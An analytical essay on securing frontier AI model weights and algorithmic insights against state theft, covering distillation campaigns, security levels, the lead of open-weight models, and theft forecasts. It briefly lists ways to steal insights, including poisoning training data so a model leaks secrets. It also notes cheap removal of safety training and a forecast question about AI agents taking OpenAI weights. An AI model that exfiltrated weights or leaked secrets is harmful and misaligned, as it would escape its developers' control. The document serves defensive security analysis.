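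Whether stronger security is worthwhile for a developer depends heavily on how much it slows research. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals, and stronger security slows its research by 10% for two years. The company would lose 2.4 months of its lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole six months, the security is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of theft by at least 40 percentage points. If research slowed by only 2%, a cut of 8 points would be enough. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much the strictest measures would reduce productivity, so it isn't surprising that they also disagreed about whether to adopt them.

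Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security because others bear part of the damage from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily falls behind competitors that don't. He wants the US government to pay for much of the research and to build secure data centres for AI, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the data centres and run them with private companies, much as it does its national laboratories.

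A developer can limit the cost of security by protecting some models more than others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the models companies use only internally, which may be more capable than any model on sale and sometimes have their safeguards removed for testing. These models don't have to serve millions of customers, so they are easier to isolate. But they are also the models researchers use most, and the essay recommends asking staff what restrictions they could work under before imposing any.

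RAND expects that developers will need help from national security agencies to meet all the SL5 requirements. A private employer can interview applicants and check references, but it can't search intelligence files for foreign contacts, and it will rarely know which of its staff a foreign service has approached. GE, for example, learned from the FBI that Xu Yanjun was interested in its engineer. Nevo also wants national security agencies to attack AI companies' systems four times a year to find weaknesses. A company that accepts such help has to let its government see a good deal of its defences. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services are willing to act against companies at home.

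## Copying a model's abilities without taking its weights

A state that can't steal a model's weights, or doesn't want to risk trying, has easier ways to get some of the model's abilities. Its companies can train their own model on the target model's answers, or learn the developer's methods. It can also download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. The best of these are only months behind the leading closed models.

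### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and saves the answers. Training then adjusts the student to make those answers more likely. For each prompt x and answer y, it tries to reduce

−log p(y | x)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. If the student gave the teacher's next word a probability of 10%, the penalty for that word is 2.3. Once the student gives it 90%, the penalty is only 0.1.

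AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They can see the probability the teacher gave every possible next word, which teaches the student more than the one word the teacher chose. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, and partly make up for this by asking the teacher to write out its reasoning step by step or by having it grade the student's own attempts.

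Limits on outgoing data can't prevent distillation, because distillation uses the same answers that the developer sells. Those answers are also cheap. At $15 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million.

### What American developers and agencies allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting abilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

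Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's copying while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

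On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, made broader accusations in a joint document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory to American developers. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also allege that distillation is core to how these companies develop models. The companies allegedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

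The advisory mainly lists which models each company distilled and for which skills, such as coding or mathematics. These lists are more specific than earlier accusations, but outsiders can't check them, and some of the dates don't fit. The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of the 12 is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out on 29 September 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. It later released updated versions of both R1 and V3, so the agencies may be wrong only about the period. Moonshot's list includes a model that OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

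The advisory calls DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the final training run, not the research before it.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately reply to the AP's questions.

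### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That is true, and Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate. But a company distilling its own model has permission, while Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of breaking its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

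American officials and some security experts call this copying theft. Just Security supports sanctions but says it is a new legal question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. It suggests that the American law against unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the companies used fraudulent accounts. It also acknowledges the charge of hypocrisy, since American developers trained their own models on text scraped from the internet. That scraping weakens the developers' moral complaint, but not the claim that the accounts were fraudulent.

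The companies allegedly lied about their identities, which is more than a breach of contract, but they did so to get access to a service that the developers sell to millions of people. They did not have to get past the defences around the weights, so the campaigns do not show how well those defences work. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) blurred this distinction by describing a White House memo on distillation as being about foreigners cracking into American networks.

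The public evidence also doesn't show that this copying is theft by a state. A government can know what its companies are doing without having commissioned it, paid for it or received the results. The Chinese army has bought systems built on DeepSeek's models, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other armies can use them too.

### What a copy gains and lacks

The best available estimate is that distillation lets a company reach a broad set of abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) bases this estimate on patchy evidence and calls it a weak guess. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation let those two companies use a quarter of the computing they would otherwise need, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold.

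Some of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models made by Alibaba. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Competition maths (AIME) | General maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
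| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium student scores close to its teacher on the general maths test but more than 20 points behind it on the science test. A company could therefore make a copy look nearly perfect by choosing a favourable test.

Copies are weaker than the original for several reasons. A smaller model can store less knowledge, and it learns only from the prompts someone thought to send. A skill that comes up in one request in ten million would appear only once or twice in 16 million random exchanges. Epoch AI adds that models usually acquire broad reasoning ability through their own large-scale trial and error, so the distiller still needs the equipment and expertise for that training. The developer may also keep its best model off the market.

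The advisory says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse than the latest leading models at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That is plausible, since a model that refuses to write attack code provides no examples of it for another model to learn from. But K3 beat the best earlier open-weight model on the same kind of task, and its weakness may instead be due to Moonshot having less computing power.

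### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A rival that learns a developer's algorithmic insights can use them in every model it trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to these insights, which include model designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and techniques for running it cheaply. From 2012 to 2023, such advances halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

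Ideas are spread across many people and documents, and they can be very short. The RAND researchers found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop said even the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

In *Security Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) supposes that a leading company's most useful new ideas each month would fit into 10 kilobytes of text, and that a thief who got 1 kilobyte of it, about a third of a page, would have done real damage. The weights in his comparison take up 2 terabytes. Dean describes the difference as about a millionfold, but 2 terabytes is 2 billion times as much as 1 kilobyte. If data could leave at only 0.8 kilobytes a second, copying compressed weights would take a thief five years, but copying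 1 kilobyte of ideas would take just over a second. A well-informed thief would need far less than Linwei Ding's 14,000 pages.

But the 1 kilobyte figure is an assumption Dean chose to define a successful theft. A short description of a method may leave out the months of adjustments that made it work, and a large training system can have tens of thousands of lines of code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories. They took most of them from the work on weights and added six:

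- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- exploiting former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- surveillance inside it
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

The 20 experts consulted were most worried about people. They rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and former employees, because those methods depend mainly on the victim's mistakes.

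The researchers then defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker that RAND used for weights. Each one adds to the weight protections at the same level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection; private copies of AI models for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
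| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Encryption between compartments; soundproof and radio-shielded rooms; strict travel rules |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by leading states | Isolated sites; no remote work; living quarters on site; nobody in two top compartments |

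The higher levels of protection for secrets would disrupt research more than equivalent protection for weights, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed about the drawbacks but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth protecting despite them. Protecting an idea is less worthwhile if others would soon find it anyway. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months.

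A thief still has to train a model to use stolen ideas, which might take three months while the leader keeps improving its own models. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, partly because leading companies also copy ideas from their smaller rivals. A state might get a threefold gain from a year's worth of stolen ideas and another threefold gain from distillation. Multiplied together, these would make a ninefold gain, but the real total would probably be lower because some of what the student model learns from the teacher model's answers comes from the same ideas.

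### What a thief could download instead

A thief who steals the best model on the market gains only its lead over the best model that anyone can download. Measurements of that lead vary.

| Who measured it | What they tested | When | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
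| UK AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The latest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI is the American government's AI testing centre, and UK AISI is its British counterpart. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's finding that the gap between open-weight and frontier models in cyber performance had narrowed from between six and ten months.

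The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap.

If the gap is seven months, a developer would only have to delay a thief by seven months, rather than five years, for the stolen model to be no better than a free one. Making 2 terabytes take that long to copy would require a limit of about 110 kilobytes a second, or 7 kilobytes a second if the thief could compress the file 16-fold. This assumes that companies keep publishing strong models. Chinese developers, for example, could stop once they have something they want to keep from the Americans.

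The gap also understates the value of stealing an unreleased model. If a developer's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, the thief gains ten months instead of seven. A few months can matter a great deal in hacking. UK AISI describes the gap as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before others get the same abilities without safeguards. A state with stolen weights could attack during that time.

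### Whether substitutes reduce the motive to steal

Cheap substitutes probably reduce companies' motive to steal weights. MiniMax wants a good model that it can sell for less than its American rivals charge, and distillation can help it make one without the legal risk of breaking into a data centre. But a security service may want the strongest hacking model, even if its developer has shown it to nobody outside the company. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so it can't copy a model like that.

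Theft also costs little compared with training a leading model, so the low price of the substitutes matters less than it seems. A state can pay for both, as the Soviet Union did when it collected open research while running spies.

Stolen weights would also make the substitutes work better. A thief could distil from its own copy without usage limits, false accounts or deliberately altered answers, and could see output probabilities that an outsider can't. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the ideas used to make them. A state that already runs a distillation programme would therefore be better placed to exploit stolen weights.

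Distillation still leaves a rival months behind, and that delay will also matter more if AI models greatly speed up AI research. If a model doubled the pace of research, a rival that stole it seven months before being able to build or download an equivalent would do 14 months' work in that time. In Dean's scenario, China steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027, although he considers ideas much easier to steal. The reasoning holds if models become that useful, but the scenario isn't evidence that such a theft will happen.

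Defending against distillation could make theft more attractive sooner. The most reliable defence is for developers to keep their best models unreleased, which would widen the gap between what a rival can copy and what it could steal. Distillation and free downloads probably make theft less attractive for models already on sale. For unreleased models, they are mostly a stopgap until a state can steal the weights.

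## Whether the historical record implies that weights will be stolen

Many people who work on AI security expect a state to steal frontier weights. The argument from history has four premises:

1. Determined states usually obtain key information about guarded technologies.
2. At least one capable state is determined to obtain frontier weights, or soon will be.
3. AI companies protect weights no better than earlier holders protected the technologies they lost.
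4. A state that stole weights could use them.

If all four are true, we should expect a theft unless the weights are protected much better than guarded technology usually has been. A state won't try very hard to steal weights it can't use, although being unable to use them doesn't make them harder to steal.

### How often determined states succeed

The tally covers 14 pairs, each matching a technology with a rival, and the rival got key information in 57 to 79% of them. The best objection is that the tally favours famous thefts and so may overstate the rate, though it also misses undiscovered ones.

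In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), who used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs the research group Palisade, argues that most attacks by states are never detected. His evidence is that most of the targets in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports. This is good evidence that many state attacks never become public. But a target list can include networks that the agency tried and failed to enter, so it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

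Just Security quotes Anthropic's finding that the Chinese campaign using Claude produced "a handful of successful intrusions" among its roughly 30 targets. If a handful means four, the campaign succeeded against about 13% of them. A state that wanted one company's weights could concentrate the same effort on that company and keep trying.

A bigger weakness in the first premise is that "key information" means something different for weights. A rival can solve a main design problem with a few pages of notes, but a thief needs nearly all of a weight file, or a compressed copy of it. The record of stolen designs is therefore better evidence about the theft of algorithmic insights than of weights.

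Digital secrets that a thief can use at once are a closer match to model weights. The US Navy's cipher keys, the NSA's and CIA's hacking tools and Microsoft's signing key were all stolen, while the internet's root key, as far as anyone knows, has not been. Four thefts in five cases is not a reliable rate, because those four cases are well known as a result of the thefts. The historical record supports the claim that determined states often succeed, but we can't tell from it whether "often" means a third of the time or nine times in ten.

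### Whether any state is determined to get weights

No government is publicly known to have ordered its spies to collect AI weights, so the evidence that states are determined to steal them is indirect. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has been hiring from the CIA. The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on state espionage, said that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. The hiring shows that AI companies fear state espionage, but it does not show that any state has decided to steal weights.

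China's treatment of its own models is more informative. Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* that Chinese officials have met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to the companies' models. A government that wants to guard its own models closely probably sees the value of other countries' models too.

States also have a new reason to want model weights. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Any large intelligence service would want those discoveries. It might get them by stealing a few documents, but if it stole the model that made them, it could use the model to make more.

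The main reason to doubt that weights will be stolen is that rivals have cheaper substitutes. They can distil a released model or download an open one that is only months behind. Banerjee adds in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices.

These substitutes don't work for a model that its developer keeps to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, but that it had no plans to release. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, argues that such internal models are the ones most worth stealing. But they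 aren't always far ahead of released models. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one it had made earlier in the year.

A state may also want a model for its own use rather than for profit. Mantic's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, a question on a forecasting site, points out that Russia depends on smuggled or Chinese chips. Russia could get more from those chips by running copies of a stolen model than by training a worse one.

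The lack of any confirmed theft is also some evidence against determination, or at least against success. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and thinks such a theft would have become public by now 40% of the time. Hearing of none should lower that belief to

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 38%

The lack of reported weight thefts is only slightly reassuring. Judging from its interests, China very probably wants the best unreleased American models.

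### Whether companies protect weights any better

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Faisal reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the paper this was "well below" what a company needs to defend against China. Anthropic replied that RAND had done the reviews without access to the company's internal systems.

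That is a fair objection to a precise rating, but Anthropic's own account is similar. In an August risk report, it said that its security wasn't good enough for its more capable models and that no leading developer met the necessary standard. Anthropic's current security standard covers state-sponsored programmes only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A state determined to get Anthropic's weights would target the company specifically, so the standard wouldn't cover it.

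Attackers without a state behind them can sometimes get into an AI company's systems. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026. Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) notes that they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, which companies use to find security holes before criminals or spies do. Such a break-in falls far short of copying the weights, but it took three people, while RAND's top class of attacker has 1,000.

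Model weights may be easier to protect than aircraft designs, because a developer can lock down one large file, whereas an aircraft maker has to share thousands of drawings with its suppliers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes this argument for capping how much data can leave the machines running the model.

But a cap is much less useful for a model that serves the public, because the model is in constant use. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, has since become less optimistic about such caps, partly because of compression and partly because developers have moved towards smaller models with more training after the initial stage.

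The US Army guarded the Manhattan Project, and no AI company has comparable protection. Model weights are easier to guard than a bomb design, but as of late 2026 developers don't seem to have taken full advantage of that. The third premise is probably true for models in public use, but it could soon be false for a model that a developer keeps in a closed cluster with strict limits on outgoing data.

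### What a thief would need to run a stolen model

Running a stolen model requires chips but no factory. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier estimates needs at least 11 chips to hold its weights. Sixteen chips, usually two servers, would leave room for the text the model is working on and cost about $640,000, at an assumed price of $40,000 each.

Running the model at scale takes more. To produce one token, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter it uses, so each chip produces about

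useful operations per second ÷ (2 × parameters used per token)

tokens a second. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and a tenth of that is useful work. If the model uses all trillion parameters for each token, the chip produces 10^14 ÷ (2 × 10^12), or 50 tokens a second. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If this one uses a tenth, the chip produces 500.

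| What the thief wants to run | Tokens per second | Chips, if the model uses all parameters | Chips, if it uses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 AI agents working at once | 500 | 16 | 16 |
| 10,000 AI agents working at once | 500,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| A public service giving 10 million users ten pages a day | 870,000 | 17,000 | 1,700 |

The table assumes that each agent writes 50 tokens a second and that a page is about 750 tokens. In the top row, memory rather than speed sets the minimum. The real numbers could be several times higher because agents read far more than they write and public demand has peaks.

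A shortage of chips would therefore hold back a thief who wanted to compete with the developer for customers, but would hardly affect an intelligence service that wanted a private team of AI hackers. China could run 10,000 agents if it gave them priority, while Russia might have to run fewer.

The thief also needs to know how the numbers fit together. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, a forum discussion, points out that a weight file lists the size of each block of numbers, and probably a useful name for it, which reveals much of the model's design. An engineer could try the common options for any missing details and see which produced sensible text. An intruder who reached the weights might also be able to copy the software that runs them.

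The fourth premise is the most likely to hold, at least for a state with its own AI industry. Chinese companies already employ people who run models of this size, and anyone can download software for serving open-weight models. The thief would need some skilled staff, but they wouldn't need the years of practice that casting turbine blades takes. Improving the stolen model or training its successor would be much harder than running it.

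### What forecasters expect

In April 2025 Dean expected the leading American company to reach security level 3 for its weights by December 2026, which is only slightly better security than the reviews in the *Financial Times* suggest. In his AI 2027 scenario, the company reaches level 5 only at the end of 2027, after the theft and with a lot of government help. He was about right on security, but that doesn't show he will be right about the theft.

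Some of his forecasts drew on polls of people at AI security events. Twenty-seven people answered the first three questions below in November 2024, and ten answered the others in early 2025.

| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030 | 78% agreed, 15% were neutral, 7% disagreed |
| No company will reach SL5 unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 63% agreed, 19% disagreed |
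| With a budget of over $100 billion, the government could bring a whole AI project to SL5 in under six months | 22% agreed, 56% disagreed |
| If a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027, the US government would find out in under a month | 47% likely |
| A US government project with 200 top researchers would include a foreign spy or coerced person, even if it chose them to avoid this | 51% likely |

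The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability they assigned to a theft. Someone who thought a theft 55% likely and someone who thought it 99% likely could both have agreed. The respondents had also chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, and people who think the problem is minor seldom attend one.

Forecasters also mean different things by good security. Dean's level 5 requires a 95% chance of defeating a top-priority attempt to steal the weights in under two months. Greenblatt calls security state-proof if a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. His standard is probably stricter because it covers a longer period. If an attacker could try again every two months with a 5% chance each time, it would succeed at least once within two years 46% of the time (1 − 0.95^12), while Greenblatt would accept only 10 to 20%. Some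 of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation, so his standard may be out of reach for a model in use.

Forecasts on narrower questions can be much lower. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that a "swarm" of AI agents had taken OpenAI weights in an incident in July 2026 (Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027*). That question isn't about theft by a state, and it requires the theft to be confirmed, so the forecast is weak evidence about the risk from China.

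No security expert of comparable standing seems to have published a forecast that states will fail to steal weights. The political scientist James Fearon is sceptical about the stakes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even AI able to match people at most useful tasks wouldn't free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still deter its rival, so it has less reason to take large risks to steal a model. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, notes that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, true or not. Chinese leaders may not share Fearon's view.

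The record of past thefts is compatible with very different forecasts. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that a capable state is determined to steal the weights, and a 60% chance that it would then succeed by 2030, should put the risk at 54%. Someone else might think that substitutes lower the first probability to 60% and better security lowers the second to 30%, which gives a risk of 18%.

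### Protection as delay

Most security only delays theft. If a developer has a 30% chance of losing its weights each year, and the years are independent, its chance of losing them within three years is 1 − 0.7^3, or 66%. But a model doesn't stay valuable that long. If open-weight models catch up after seven months, a thief who wants to gain on the competition has to steal the model before then.

| Chance of loss per year | Chance of loss in a model's first 7 months | Chance of loss within 3 years |
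|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 66% |
| 10% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 3% | 14% |

Greenblatt's standard works out to a yearly risk of about 5 to 11%, so it roughly covers the bottom two rows.

Even at a 30% yearly risk of theft, a new model has an 81% chance of not being stolen while it is most valuable. A theft during that period would come about halfway through on average, so the thief would gain three or four months. This is much less than the "potentially years of technological advantage" that Gekker and colleagues say a theft could erase. Their claim would be more plausible if rivals stopped publishing strong models, or if the thief used the stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

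The calculation is too optimistic if the thief keeps access. John Walker gave the Soviet Union the US Navy's new cipher keys for years, and a spy or hidden intruder at an AI company could likewise take each new model as soon as the company finished training it. Replacing the model would then not help, so a developer has to find intruders as well as slow them down to benefit from delay.

A stolen model also stays dangerous after it stops being the best. One that could help design a biological weapon in 2027 could still do so in 2030. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little once someone else has the weights. Ladish says his group removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars. The theft adds less danger once anyone can download an equally capable model. But developers and governments may decide that such models are too dangerous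 to publish, in which case the added danger remains, and those are the models whose theft would matter most.

### Spending, government help and planning for a loss

If the main concern is keeping a lead over rivals, the first few months of a model's life deserve most of the security budget. A developer could keep its newest model in a closed cluster with tight limits on outgoing data, and relax them as competitors catch up. The government could help most by warning developers. The Cipher Brief proposes classified briefings on which companies foreign spies are targeting, and a centre where AI companies could share information about attacks. Planning for a theft would mainly mean making sure it is detected quickly, because a government that doesn't know about it will overestimate its country's lead.

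If the main concern is misuse, a delay of a few months isn't enough, and developers would need something close to SL5 for their most dangerous models. Ladish guesses that this would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thinks commercial incentives are enough for SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not for SL5. If he is even roughly right, the government would have to pay for much of the work, as Nevo proposes, or require all developers to do it.

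Planning for a loss is also harder if misuse is the concern. Nobody can take back stolen weights, so most of the preparation has to go into protecting whatever a thief might attack with the model. Software makers can use the model to find and repair flaws before a rival has it. In December 2026 eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged organisations to adopt, as soon as possible, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Adopting it would also limit the damage if a rival obtained the AI companies' discoveries about current encryption. For some models there may be no adequate preparation, and a developer that can't protect such a model has a good reason not to train it yet.

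If the sceptics are right that states will settle for substitutes, SL3 may be enough for most models, and a crash programme to reach SL5 would waste a lot of money and slow research. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a forum post, suggests that better security could also encourage countries to race harder, because winning an AI race is worth more if the loser can't steal the winner's model. The post presents this effect as plausible rather than likely. Miles Brundage, in the volume with Fearon's essay, argues that AI companies are already racing hard enough to cut corners on safety and security. If so, weak security hasn't done much to slow the race.
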